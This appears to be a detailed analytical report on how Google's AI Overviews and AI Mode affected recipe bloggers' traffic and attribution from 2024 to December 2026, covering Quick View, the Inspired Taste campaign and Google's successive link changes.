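These results don't contradict the experiment, because most visits in the Wikipedia data were never exposed to an Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, the data include other search engines, and Google showed Overviews for only some searches in 2024. If the whole 5.45% drop came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by nearly 14%. That is a rough upper figure, since Google had extended Overviews to other English-speaking countries before the end of the year.

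The comparison shows that a recipe site's losses depend heavily on how often its readers see an AI Overview. An Overview can greatly reduce clicks from the searches where it appears but lower a site's total visits by only a few percent, if most of the site's readers arrive through other searches or live where Google doesn't show Overviews.

### The thinner evidence on AI Mode

None of these results covers AI Mode, which Google changed in March. Agarwal and Sen's experiment also sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode whenever they searched. Those who kept using it made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google, and 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60%.

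The researchers called this part of the experiment exploratory, with good reason. Many people removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually happy to read an answer without clicking. They were also using AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which would tend to overstate the clicks from AI Mode. AI Mode probably sends fewer people to recipe sites than ordinary search does, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

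The causal evidence is better for Reddit, a network of discussion forums, though it covers comments rather than visits. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared ordinary communities with those for adult content, which Google's AI answers don't cite. AI Overviews had increased activity in the ordinary communities, apparently by helping people discover them. After AI Mode launched globally on 21 August 2025, that benefit shrank, and it shrank most in communities about things people have to try before they can judge them. Recipes fit that description well. But Reddit is unusual because Google cites it often and has a data-sharing agreement with it, and few recipe sites could expect a similar initial boost.

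None of these studies reports a separate result for recipes. Even the share of recipe searches that bring up an Overview is unclear. Search Engine Journal once found that "chicken cordon bleu" produced one, while "chicken cordon bleu recipe" brought up ordinary recipe results. That pattern didn't hold when Ostrom tried two searches during the podcast in early 2026: "green smoothie recipe" produced no Overview, but "chicken salad recipe" produced one with ingredients, instructions and a preparation time.

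### How much of the loss AI answers can explain

In the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews made about 19% fewer clicks to outside sites across all searches than people who didn't. As a rough estimate, a site whose searches bring up Overviews as often as average would therefore lose about a fifth of its clicks from search. Ostrom quoted a similar fall of 15% for food sites, but the two figures measure different things, so the match may be luck.

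As much as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website, according to SparkToro figures cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. SparkToro's figure for 2024 was nearly 60%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of searches that led to a visit fell from a little over 40% to about 32%, again a loss of roughly a fifth.

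A site with more exposure could lose much more, about 47% of its clicks if every search that used to lead to it now had an Overview at the top and the experiment's average held. Gargano's 40% loss is below that, but AI Overviews could explain all of it only if they had spread from almost none of her searches to almost all of them within a year. Forrest's 80% loss is well above it. AI answers probably replaced her pages far more completely than the average page, which is believable for the banana article, and the lost web stories, ranking changes and other causes probably also did much of the damage.

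A full AI recipe may also deter more clicks than the average Overview. If so, these estimates are too low for recipe sites. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with recipe searches alone and recording whether each Overview contained a full recipe.

AI Mode can explain only a small part of the traffic that recipe sites lost before March 2026. Even if it had handled 6.8% of searches in 2025, its share in October 2026, and had never sent anyone to an outside site, it could hardly have removed more than about 7% of clicks, unless cooks used it far more than other people did. AI Overviews, which appear on the ordinary results page, probably caused most of the losses due to Google's AI before the March update.

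## The bloggers' campaign and Google's first changes, October 2024 to February 2026

Before AI Mode existed, food bloggers had resisted another Google feature that let cooks read a recipe without visiting the site. In October 2024 Google began testing Quick View, a button on the photos in its recipe results. Cooks who tapped it stayed on Google and saw the ingredients, instructions and other content, according to Android Central's *Google is working with publishers to show you a Quick View*. Tom Critchlow, a search specialist, noticed the button and told Barry Schwartz, who founded the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. Critchlow thought Google was extracting most of the page, including images and readers' comments. Quick View linked to the recipe site, but Schwartz wrote in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Quick View Button For Recipes That Keep You On Google* (2024) that he couldn't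 see why anyone would use the link.

Google told Schwartz that it had partnered with "a limited number of creators", but its statement didn't mention payment. Marc McCollum of Raptive, a media company that represents creators, later told Bloomberg that Google did pay the participants, but not nearly enough to cover their lost advertising income. Raptive estimated that traffic to food blogs would fall by half if Google fully introduced the feature, according to The Star's *Google ends recipe pilot that left creators fearing web-traffic hit* (2025). Raptive had a stake in that traffic, and the article doesn't explain how the company made its estimate.

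Google said Quick View let people decide whether a recipe interested them before visiting the site, but ordinary recipe cards already do that without showing the instructions.

On 1 July 2025 Google confirmed that it had ended the test, saying only that it experiments continually and learns from the results. Tomiko Harvey, a food and travel blogger who had attended a Google creator summit in May, saw the decision as an acknowledgment of creators' feedback. So did Mediavine, which represents nearly 17,000 creators and had raised their concerns with Google during the test. Mediavine's *Recipe Quick View Pilot Shelved* said Google ended the test because it had concluded that the feature couldn't adequately support creators. Google hasn't confirmed this. Mediavine's explanation is more than a guess, since it had taken part in the talks, but it also had an interest in claiming success.

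Quick View was better for bloggers than the AI answers that outlasted it. It showed one site's recipe instead of a mixture, and Google paid the sites that took part. Its main fault was that it kept cooks from visiting those sites. After dropping it, Google kept showing full AI recipes in AI Overviews, which also kept cooks from visiting. Google didn't pay the sites for these recipes, and the recipes were untested.

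### From a trade complaint to national television

The Gallaghers complained about AI Overviews while Google was still testing Quick View. On 11 March 2025, they posted on X about inaccurate full AI recipes and about citations that sent readers to yellow-highlighted text partway down the recipe page, as Search Engine Roundtable later showed.

The dispute reached a national audience at Thanksgiving, with a Bloomberg report on 26 November and coverage on CBS Mornings by 28 November. According to The Star, bloggers told Bloomberg that this was the first holiday season in which consumers were starting to trust AI answers. That gave people outside web publishing a reason to care about the dispute, because their own dinners might fail.

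At about the same time, the team behind NotebookLM, Google's AI research and note-taking tool, caused a smaller dispute by posting an AI-generated infographic of a Thanksgiving stuffing recipe. Jessica Merchant of the blog How Sweet Eats recognized it as essentially her own recipe, copied word for word. Google deleted the post after someone pointed this out publicly, PiunikaWeb reported. Google could resolve this dispute by removing a single post its staff had published, but it can't do that with AI Mode's changing recipes.

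On 1 December Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search, announced several features for publishers on LinkedIn. One was the worldwide launch of Preferred Sources, which lets people choose sites they want to see more often in Top Stories. Fox said people clicked through to a site twice as often after selecting it. Top Stories shows news, however, so this was of little use to recipe sites. Fox also promised more links in AI Mode's answers, which was closer to what bloggers wanted.

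Adam Gallagher replied to this announcement the next day with his complaint to Fox about branded searches. He added that other recipe sites had the same problem and that the AI recipes used Inspired Taste's photos and videos. He asked for "an official channel" to resolve it. Schwartz shared the complaint on X, where it had 18,900 views when PPC Land reported on it. On 10 December Google announced a paid pilot for news publishers, including Der Spiegel and The Guardian, but didn't mention recipe publishers. Google had ended a test in which it paid recipe publishers five months earlier.

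Joanne Gallagher raised the complaint with the couple's readers in a video on 5 December. She called it "a bit of a rant" and said they were starting to warn people about AI recipes that carried bloggers' names. PPC Land said the later television coverage shifted the complaint from business competition to consumer protection.

NBC almost certainly broadcast its interview with the couple on Friday 19 December. Adam Gallagher thanked the network in a post on Sunday 21 December, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, and said the interview had aired on "Friday". PPC Land gives the broadcast date as 21 December, the date of his post. In an undated description of a holiday video on the subject, NBC News warned about chatbots and AI recipes without naming Google, so the publicity didn't put pressure on Google alone.

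The Gallaghers had few other ways to put pressure on Google. Inspired Taste blocks ChatGPT, which had sent it only about 80 clicks in six months, but it needs to appear in Google's results. In Food Blogger Pro's *What Food Bloggers Need to Know About AI Search*, published in April 2026, Adam Gallagher said he also expected the major lawsuits over AI to take years. He called the couple's method "polite shaming". They posted screenshots and videos, tagged particular executives, and kept the tone civil so that those executives would keep reading. He said engineers he had met at Google had often never seen the kind of result he was complaining about.

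### What the Gallaghers asked for

The couple wanted AI answers to cite the right page when using their recipes. A correct citation would help them get credit, but it would bring visits only if cooks clicked on it. An official complaints channel would let bloggers report errors, although Google would have to fix the cause of an error and not just the answer reported.

In his NPR interview of 25 January 2026, Adam Gallagher said that AI training was fine "if we can opt in or out". Opting out of training alone wouldn't remove a recipe from AI Mode, because the system also retrieves pages when it answers a question.

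They also wanted Google to stop presenting full AI recipes under their name. By the April interview, Adam Gallagher went further, asking Google to link directly to creators instead of giving a full AI recipe by default for any recipe search, whether or not it named a site. This demand would do the most to restore visits, because most of the cooks a site hopes to attract don't type its name.

It would also be the biggest concession for Google, since some people presumably like getting a recipe at once. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that cooks might not miss the instant recipe much, since hiding AI Overviews barely changed how satisfied people were. But the experiment covered all kinds of searches, so the result may not apply to recipes.

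### Changes that Google didn't announce

Google made or tested several changes to AI recipe results during these months. It did not announce any of the changes listed here, which became known only because outsiders noticed them.

| Date | What appeared | First observer | Check by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recipe ideas in an AI feature, with filters for ingredients | A user on X | None reported |
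| 4 October 2025 | Recipe cards above a shorter AI Overview | Inspired Taste | Schwartz saw it too |
| 30 December 2025 | No synthesized recipes on several branded queries | Glenn Gabe | None reported |
| 21 January 2026 | Recipe carousels on broad searches; lower, shorter AI Overviews on branded ones | Adam Gallagher | Schwartz saw it too |
| February 2026 | Dishes in AI answers that opened a panel with links | Tom Critchlow | Gallagher couldn't reproduce it |

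The October design was close to what the Gallaghers wanted on the ordinary results page. It replaced the full AI recipe with a basic overview and put links to recipe sites at the top. "Credit where it's due," they wrote, and the next day they posted an example from a search that included their brand name. Google was evidently only testing the design, or showing it to some users, because two months later the couple were again posting examples of full AI recipes from searches for their dishes.

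On the morning of 30 December, Gabe checked several of the searches that had produced synthesized recipes under the Inspired Taste name. He found none, and the site itself ranked prominently. Results from one morning aren't enough to tell whether Google had made a lasting fix or was running another test.

The January change was broader. A search for "lemon chicken thighs" now brought up a recipe carousel, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Makes Recipe Results More Publisher Friendly* (2026). For "inspired taste pork loin", the AI Overview moved down the page and listed only key ingredients. Cooks can't make the dish from that list alone, so they were less likely to end up with a bad meal and had less reason to skip the site. Gallagher still found problems with citations to Inspired Taste's own recipe pages. Schwartz saw the new results too, but noted that not everyone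 did.

AI Mode was still producing full recipes under bloggers' names in February, as the Gallaghers' key lime pie video showed. Adam Gallagher later said that after the January change, someone who searched for Inspired Taste's hummus might see a harmless AI Overview about what hummus is. Tapping "show more", he said, then opened AI Mode, which gave a full synthesized recipe under the site's name, often with the site's own photo.

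The February test was the first of these changes that clearly resembled Google's March update to AI Mode. Critchlow said he saw it in AI Mode, although the headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Links In Recipe AI Overviews* (2026) places it in AI Overviews. Tapping a dish opened a panel with another AI Overview at the top and, eventually, links to websites. Gallagher was pleased to see links at all, but he objected that in some of Critchlow's examples the cook had to start from a full AI recipe to reach them. He said he couldn't support any design that began that way.

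### Whether the campaign caused the changes

Adam Gallagher believes that the couple's pushback, together with Raptive's advocacy, reduced the number of branded synthesized recipes in AI Overviews. The timing offers some support for this. Gabe found the improvement less than two weeks after the NBC broadcast, on searches the couple had publicized, and the wider change followed three weeks later.

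The October test is the main evidence that press coverage wasn't the only cause of Google's changes. Google tried recipe cards above a short overview, even on a branded query, seven weeks before the Bloomberg report. The coverage therefore can't have prompted the design, though it may have affected when Google brought the layout back and how many people saw it. The bloggers' earlier complaints could have influenced the design, since the Gallaghers had been posting about AI recipes since at least March 2025 and the dispute over Quick View had shown Google what creators objected to. The NPR interview came four days after the January change, so it can't have prompted that change.

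Google also changes its recipe results so often that almost any campaign would have coincided with a change. Search Engine Roundtable reported a test of carousel navigation in December 2023 and different sizes of recipe card in October 2025, though the latter may have been a bug. Some changes have hurt recipe sites. In February 2024, for example, many sites dropped out of the recipe carousel.

On 9 December the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, which gave the company another reason to treat publishers better. Google had also begun using a new model, Gemini 3, in AI Overviews, according to Gallagher. A new model could produce fewer or more false brand names even if no one at Google had made a decision about recipes.

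Results for bloggers who hadn't complained would help separate these explanations. If Google was reacting only to embarrassing examples, searches for those bloggers' sites should have stayed as bad as before. Nobody appears to have checked this systematically in December. The change to "lemon chicken thighs", a search that names no site, suggests that by January Google was doing more than repairing the Gallaghers' results.

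Google's only explicit statement about its motives concerns a later change, the March update. According to Search Engine Land, Robby Stein announced it by writing, "We've heard feedback on recipe results in AI Mode." Recipe bloggers had been the most visible critics of those results, and the Gallaghers had tagged Stein by name in December, so it is reasonable to think that their complaints were part of that feedback. But Stein didn't say whose feedback mattered most, and he was writing about AI Mode, whereas the clearest improvements in December and January were on the ordinary results page.

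## The AI Mode update of 4 March 2026

Google announced the March change, whereas outsiders had found its winter changes to recipe results by repeating the same searches. In a post on X with a short video, Robby Stein wrote that people looking for meal ideas such as "easy dinners for two" could now tap a dish to see links to recipe sites and a short overview "to help with inspiration".

Stein said Google also planned to add information such as cook times to more recipe results, because testers had found it useful for choosing a recipe. He gave no date and said there was "more work to be done", according to Search Engine Journal, which printed the post in full. The post's stated aim, to "better connect people with recipe creators on the web", addresses only the complaint about lost visits. The post didn't mention merged recipes, wrong quantities or false credit.

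The promise to add cook times was modest, since Google's ordinary recipe cards can already show them. Cook times help a cook with half an hour choose between two links, but they give no reason to open either one to someone who already has a full AI recipe. Southern didn't include them in the details listed when Google redesigned the links in June.

### From the search box to a recipe site

Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal tried the feature on the day of the announcement, using variations on Stein's example such as "easy recipes for two". AI Mode's answer began with a text summary, and he had to scroll down to a new topic to find clickable photos of dishes. Clicking one opened a panel on the right with recipe images and a summary of the dish, and another click took him to a recipe site.

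After typing the query, he had to scroll once and click twice. Opening a recipe card in Google's ordinary results takes one click, though the cook may have to scroll past an AI Overview first.

Montti worried most about the first of the two clicks, because the photos looked decorative and he thought people might not realize they could click them. He tested only a few searches, apparently on a desktop computer, and AI Mode's layout varies from one answer to the next. Stein's wording ("tap on the dish") suggests that Google had phones in mind, where the photos may have been easier or harder to find.

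Some cooks drop out at each step, and the losses compound. For example, if 100 people ask AI Mode for dinner ideas, 60 scroll far enough to see the photos, and half of those click one, then 30 people open a panel. If 45% of them stop there, 16 or 17 reach a recipe site.

The 60 and the half are made-up figures, but the 45% comes from a study of shopping. *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals* (Indig and Johnson, 2025) covers 37 American adults who completed about 250 tasks in AI Mode while researchers recorded their screens. When people opened a product preview, which resembles the dish panel, they went no further 45% of the time. Across all the tasks, the median number of clicks to outside sites was zero.

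In the hypothetical example, Google could send recipe sites more visitors without adding links, by making the photos look clickable. If 45 of the 60 people then clicked one, about 25 would reach a site, 50% more than before.

None of the study's tasks involved food, and recipes could draw more or fewer outside clicks than products. A cook who likes the look of a dish still needs a recipe, but can ask AI Mode to synthesize one in the same conversation. By contrast, two of the study's tasks required shoppers to visit a seller and put an item in a cart, and those two tasks produced about two thirds of all outside clicks.

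The position of the links may matter too. Indig reported in a second article on the same study, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode SEO Impact*, that links within AI Mode's text drew about 27% more clicks than the panel of citations on the right. Stein had said that people were more likely to click links embedded in the answer, where they have more context. The March design put the recipe links in a side panel. The comparison is rough because most of the links in the text opened another panel instead of an outside page, so the 27% doesn't measure visits to websites.

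The study also offers some support for Google's design. When AI Mode showed a row of products with photos, participants clicked it 34 times out of 65, and Indig thought the photos were one likely reason. People told to buy something are unusually ready to click, but photos of dishes could also attract clicks if cooks knew the photos were links.

On Google's ordinary results page, a search for "easy dinners for two" often leads to a list of dishes on a recipe site, where the cook clicks one of them. Both clicks open pages that carry the site's advertising. In AI Mode, the first click opens a Google panel, so a recipe site earns nothing until the second. The update therefore gave sites a way to be found in AI Mode, but cooks still browsed on Google before choosing a dish.

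### What changed for each kind of search

About two weeks after the announcement, Adam Gallagher said in his interview with Food Blogger Pro that he was seeing the new links for vague searches such as "ground tacos", which names a dish but doesn't ask for a recipe. He wasn't seeing them for "ground taco recipe".

| Kind of query | Example | What the update changed | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
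| Meal-idea | "easy dinners for two" | Dishes open a panel with a short overview and links to recipe sites | AI text comes first, and the links take two clicks |
| Unbranded, without "recipe" | "ground tacos" | More links, by Gallagher's account | An AI summary still comes before the links |
| Unbranded, with "recipe" | "ground taco recipe" | Nothing that Gallagher could see | A full AI recipe by default |
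| Branded | "inspired taste hummus" | Nothing that Gallagher could see | A full AI recipe by default, often under the site's name |

The searches in the last two rows matter most to the bloggers' complaint. Someone who types "recipe" has said what they want and is probably close to cooking. Google still gave that person complete instructions, while it gave links to someone with only a vague idea of dinner.

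Gallagher's account is one blogger's experience, and he said that Google's tests come and go too quickly to follow. But the host, Bjork Ostrom, who owns the recipe site Pinch of Yum, tried "ground taco recipe" in AI Mode while they were talking. His result supports the third row and shows that AI Mode can name a site that isn't in the search. According to the answer, Pinch of Yum had no separate recipe for ground beef tacos. The answer also contained praise for the site's taco meat method, followed by a seasoning ratio credited to Pinch of Yum and another site, Love and Lemons. The link beside the ratio went to a third site, Mom's Dinner.

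Ostrom had just asked AI Mode about Pinch of Yum's chocolate chip cookies, which may be why the name came up again. But ordinary users also ask one question after another, and AI Mode encourages them to. Neither Pinch of Yum nor Love and Lemons would want its name on a recipe it hadn't written, and the March links did nothing to prevent that.

For meal ideas, the update could also reduce the number of bad dinners if cooks followed the links and the linked sites tested their recipes. Cooks who stayed in AI Mode and asked for instructions were no safer than before.

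### Inspired Taste's two priorities

The Gallaghers replied the same day in an X thread that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reproduced in part. They wrote that "by far, the highest priority" was for Google to stop showing full synthesized recipes by default in AI Mode and AI Overviews when people search for a recipe, especially when they name a site. They attached an example they said they had recorded minutes earlier. Another high priority was to remove AI Overviews that compete directly with their pages, again especially on searches that name a site.

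Stein's update met neither of the couple's requests. Their first concerned people looking for a recipe, but the update dealt with people who hadn't yet chosen a dish. Their second concerned the ordinary results page, which a change to AI Mode couldn't affect.

Gallagher told Food Blogger Pro that the couple tried to be very clear about what they wanted, because telling Google to "fix everything" gives its engineers nothing specific to work on. The two priorities are specific enough to act on. Google knew how to build a results page that came close to meeting the first, because it had tested one in October.

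Rajan Patel of Google replied, "Really appreciate the feedback." He made no commitment on the company's behalf, but Gallagher, who was used to executives reading his posts without answering, called the reply "amazing".

Gallagher also called Stein's announcement "massive", while describing AI Mode's recipe results as "a complete mess". He believed it was the first time since the launch of AI Overviews that Google had promised improvements for a particular subject, though he said he could be wrong. He saw the announcement as an opening for more pressure and urged other bloggers to post screenshots of the recipes that were still wrong. He recalled Google saying that "massive improvements" were coming, but Stein had promised only cook times and unspecified future updates.

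Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable doubted that the change would solve the problem of synthesized recipes. He thought it might bring recipe sites more clicks, but was "really not sure how much".

### A recipe widget that led into AI Mode

On 5 March, Search Engine Roundtable reported another change that the Gallaghers had noticed. In the previous 24 to 48 hours, they had started to see a recipe widget on Google's ordinary results page with a prompt to continue in AI Mode. The widget appeared even when the search included a site's name. The couple said that people who continued to AI Mode got full AI recipes "riddled with errors", now with more of Inspired Taste's photos and videos.

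Schwartz described the widget as a test. Google doesn't seem to have announced it, so it is unclear how many people saw it. Schwartz wondered whether Google was using it to push more people into the new recipe experience in AI Mode.

The widget was particularly bad for branded queries because Google had improved how it displayed results for them in January. If the widget worked as intended, it moved people from that improved display to AI Mode, which still showed a full recipe by default.

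Follow-up questions in AI Overviews also went directly to AI Mode, as Search Engine Roundtable had reported in late January, and the "show more" button led there too. On a phone, where Inspired Taste gets most of its visitors, AI Mode then filled the screen with the person's original search already entered, Gallagher told Food Blogger Pro. To return to the ordinary results, the person had to find an X in the top right corner.

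The couple also accused Google of breaking its own rules against scaled content abuse, Google's term for publishing large amounts of content that adds little value. The Gallaghers said any other site that did what AI Mode does would be guilty of it. Those rules decide which websites may appear in Google's results, so they don't formally apply to an answer that Google writes itself. The comparison is still fair, because a blogger who used AI to merge other people's recipes by the thousand, without cooking any of them, would risk losing her place in Google Search.

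### A first step, or better links in the wrong place

The announcement can be read as a first step toward fixing the problem, since Google admitted that its work was incomplete, named recipes as the subject, and released an update the same day. Meal ideas were a sensible place to begin, because Google could add links there without taking anything away from users. Stein referred to his March post when Google changed the recipe links again at the end of June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Improves Links For Recipes, Again* (2026).

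The less generous reading is that Google improved the links inside a product that was taking searches away from recipe sites. The best evidence is the widget, which appeared in the same few days and led people away from a page with more direct links. The two changes may not have been part of one plan, but the result for a recipe site would be the same. Stein was responsible for AI products, and the widget was on the ordinary results page, so different teams could have been pursuing different goals.

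There are also signs that Google didn't design the panel especially for recipes. Search Engine Roundtable showed a similar panel for shopping results, which Sachin Patel had posted on X on 5 March, with reviews, delivery times and a note that the item was in stock. Given this and Critchlow's similar test in February, Google may have been building a general way to explore the things named in an AI answer, and then presented the recipe version as a response to the bloggers. The links would be just as useful in that case, but a panel suits a shop better than a recipe site, because a shopper who reads it and buys the item still pays the shop, while a recipe site depends on people visiting it.

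Whether websites gained or lost clicks overall depends on how many extra clicks the new links brought and how many searches moved into AI Mode. In an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people made 0.36 outside clicks per search in AI Mode and 0.52 in ordinary Google. At those rates, the new links would have to raise AI Mode's clicks per search by 44% to match ordinary Google.

A smaller improvement could still help if few searches moved. Suppose AI Mode handles 1,000 recipe searches and the new links raise its click rate by 10%, from 0.36 to 0.396 clicks per search. Websites gain 36 clicks. Each search that the widget moves into AI Mode produces 0.396 clicks instead of 0.52, a loss of 0.124, so about 290 moved searches would cancel the gain. These numbers are illustrative, but recipe sites could lose visitors overall in this way even as AI Mode's links got better.

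The little evidence available suggests that cooks are less happy with AI Mode than with ordinary Google, which makes the widget harder for Google to defend. Participants whom Agarwal and Sen assigned to AI Mode rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it substantially lower than people using ordinary Google did. Having to use AI Mode for every search may have annoyed them, but those who gave up on it probably liked it even less.

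Recipe sites couldn't tell from their own records which effect was larger. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that, in the week of the update, links in AI Mode's sidebar weren't passing on the referrer, which normally identifies the page a visitor came from. A fix was expected, but a blogger could have received visits from these links without knowing their source. Gallagher said later that month that he still couldn't tell whether the new links had brought Inspired Taste any clicks. Google could count them, but Stein's announcement gave no figures from the testers he mentioned and no estimate of how many visits Google expected to send.

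## The further recipe changes from June to December 2026

On 30 June 2026 Google put links to recipe sites at the top of AI Mode's answers. Robby Stein announced on X that the links would appear for "relevant recipe queries", with images and details such as the creator's name, ratings and number of ingredients. In his example, the links appeared in a carousel, according to Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026).

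Stein presented this as a continuation of the work he had described in March. Southern noted that Stein didn't say which countries, languages, devices or searches it covered. Schwartz wrote in *Google makes recipes in AI Mode more publisher friendly* that Google had added the details for "some recipes". Bloggers who saw no cards the next day therefore couldn't tell whether Google had left out their site, country or search.

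### One tap instead of two

With the March panel, a cook looking for dinner ideas had to notice that a dish's photo was clickable, tap it, and then choose a link. The June cards appear first in the answer, and one tap takes the cook to the recipe site and its ads.

In the earlier hypothetical example, 16 or 17 of every 100 people reached a recipe site through the panel. The cards would match that if one person in six tapped a card. But Google built the panel for people who hadn't chosen a dish. Many people who see the cards have already chosen one, so they are closer to cooking, but they can also get a full AI recipe in the same answer and have less need to visit a recipe site.

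The ingredient count could also help a cook spot a bad AI recipe. AI Mode's key lime pie left out the cream, zest and sugar in Inspired Taste's version, so the count on a card for the real recipe would probably have been higher than the number of ingredients AI Mode listed below it. Few cooks are likely to count, and the check would miss a wrong quantity, such as three egg yolks instead of five.

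The details on the cards resemble those sites supply through structured data, but Southern reported that Stein didn't say whether a site needs that markup to get a card. *Google Shows How Structured Data Reaches AI Mode Answers* (Southern, 2026) describes a slide that Google showed at an event for site owners. Markup reaches AI Mode through Google's index, as part of what Google has stored about the things a page describes, and AI Mode doesn't read the page's raw markup when someone searches. If the cards work this way, a blogger who corrects a mistake in her markup may have to wait for Google to index the page again before the card changes.

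A card doesn't prove that anyone has tested the recipe. Sites write their own markup, including the rating, and an AI-run site that has copied a blogger's recipes can fill in the same fields. Stein didn't explain in the post how Google picks the recipes for the cards.

### The AI recipe below the cards

Inspired Taste thanked Stein for the update and called it "a big step in the right direction". But in their reply, which Search Engine Roundtable printed in full, the Gallaghers said that a full AI recipe still appeared by default below the cards. They said that in many cases Google presented it as Inspired Taste's official recipe, and even told cooks to follow "our recipe below". They said these recipes ranged from "verbatim plagiarism to wildly inaccurate representations" of their work, and that the default AI recipe "really needs to go".

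The cards could make this false credit more convincing, because a genuine card makes it easier to believe that the recipe is genuine too. A cook who searches for Inspired Taste's hummus now sees a card with the site's name and photo, followed by a complete recipe under the same name. But a suspicious cook can now open the original with one tap, whereas in March the Gallaghers had complained that AI Mode cited only other sites.

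The update helps people who already wanted to visit a recipe site more than those who were content to cook from what Google gave them. Google could have reached the second group by shortening the text below the cards, as it did in the design it tested on its ordinary results page the previous October.

The recipes themselves may have improved. Search Engine Roundtable's article ended by saying that the results were at least "less Frankensteined up these days", but it gave no count to support this. The Gallaghers' mention of verbatim plagiarism suggests one way this could be true without helping them. An AI that copies one recipe closely makes fewer errors than one that merges several, but it also produces a better substitute for the page it copied.

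Most of the published reaction came from one couple, the Gallaghers. Android Authority wrote that food writers remained wary, but the only comment it quoted matches a sentence in the Gallaghers' reply. Other bloggers may well have agreed with them, since the design affected anyone with a recipe in Google's index.

### More links out of Google, and more into AI Mode

Over the following months, Google made it easier both to leave its AI answers and to stay in them. In August, some AI Overviews on desktop computers began to open fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box that starts a conversation in AI Mode. Google hadn't announced the change. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Chris Long, co-founder of a search agency, pointed it out on X. An expanded Overview takes up more of the screen, so recipe sites in the ordinary results appear further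 down.

In September, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was ending AI Overviews with links that looked normal but opened follow-up questions in AI Mode. A cook who tapped one expecting a website would get another AI answer.

Google announced changes in the other direction on 15 October. In the Google blog post *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) promised clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. None of the changes were specific to recipes, but several could affect recipe answers.

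Google said that links within the text would appear "higher up in responses more frequently" (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). Indig's study suggests that a link's position matters, but more links in a full AI recipe also create more chances to credit the wrong site, as happened when Bjork Ostrom asked about ground tacos in March.

*Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google was also testing a section for official websites at the top of an AI Mode answer. This would help someone who types "inspired taste hummus" and wants that site's page. However, Google's example was about an airline refund, and it isn't clear whether a blog would count as the official source for its own hummus recipe.

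The links at the end of some answers, under the heading "Dive Deeper", gained thumbnails and what Google called a "more clickable design". A photo may attract more attention than text, but in a recipe answer these links presumably come after the last cooking step, when the reader already has everything needed to start cooking.

Another test made creators' names clickable on videos in AI Mode. The name links to a profile page on Google, so reaching the creator's own site takes at least one more click. That may limit its use to the Gallaghers, who had complained that Google used their videos beside AI recipes. Gangwar reported that such profiles were available only in the United States, to creators with a sizable following, which would exclude smaller recipe sites.

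Barry Schwartz doubted that any of these changes would bring sites more visits. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* (2026), he commended Google for trying but wrote that its efforts to drive clicks from AI search seemed to "continue to fail". He gave no traffic figures, so this is an experienced observer's impression. It is plausible, because Chapekis and colleagues found that users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. Even if a better design tripled that rate, sites would get only about three visitors per 100 such visits.

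Gangwar was also unsure whether the new links could offset publishers' lost traffic. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that Google made the announcement while brands and news publishers were warning of a sharp decline.

### Carousels for searches that name no site

The most recent change may be the most valuable to recipe sites. By 4 December, Adam Gallagher was seeing recipe carousels in AI Mode for searches that named a dish but no site. Glenn Gabe posted that day that he was seeing them too and called it "awesome". Schwartz got the same result with his butter sandwich search.

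Three people got the same result, which is good evidence that the carousels exist but doesn't show how many searches bring them up. It is also uncertain what Google changed. Schwartz wrote that carousels had "supposedly" been limited to branded queries, but Stein mentioned no such limit in the June post. Google may have widened the feature in December, or may have been widening it for some time before anyone reported it.

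The March update appeared to miss these searches, which are how sites reach new readers. A carousel on a branded query mainly helps a site keep readers who were already looking for it.

Sites will have to share the benefit, because a cook who wants any good butter sandwich recipe will probably open one or two cards. Well-known sites may do best if cooks choose by name or by number of ratings. Gallagher thought Google was "starting to prioritize trusted recipes". That is a reasonable reading of the design, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

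Schwartz didn't report whether a full AI recipe still appeared below the December cards. It probably still appears for at least some searches, because the last clear account of it is the Gallaghers' complaint about the June design, and Google didn't include removing it among the changes it announced in October. Gallagher didn't complain about the AI recipe in his quoted December remarks, which is a slight reason for optimism because he and Joanne had objected to it in almost every earlier response to Google. But a short post about carousels might not mention everything on the page.

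### The missing click figures

Neither Google nor the two companies that represent many recipe sites, Raptive and Mediavine, appear to have published figures on clicks to those sites after the March, June or December changes. No individual blogger seems to have done so either. The December carousels are too new for useful data, but the June cards had been live for five months.

Site owners can't easily tell how many clicks they get from Google's AI features. On 3 June, the day the British regulator imposed its rule on attribution and other uses of web content in AI, Google launched a report on AI features for site owners. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) lists impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates as the report's contents, but not clicks or the searches people typed. Google first gave the report to a subset of websites, and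 by 23 June some users could see it for American sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

A blogger with this report can learn that her key lime pie recipe appeared in AI answers 10,000 times in July, but not how many of those appearances led to a visit. She also can't separate people who searched for her site from people who searched for any key lime pie recipe. Her overall search figures include clicks, but they combine AI answers with ordinary results.

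When Schwartz asked for click data in October, Google told him, "We're continuing to work with website owners" to find out what would help them, and promised more metrics over time. It had said nearly the same thing when it launched the report in June. Schwartz replied that site owners had already told Google what they wanted, and pointed out that clicks are the top metric in Google's advertising business.

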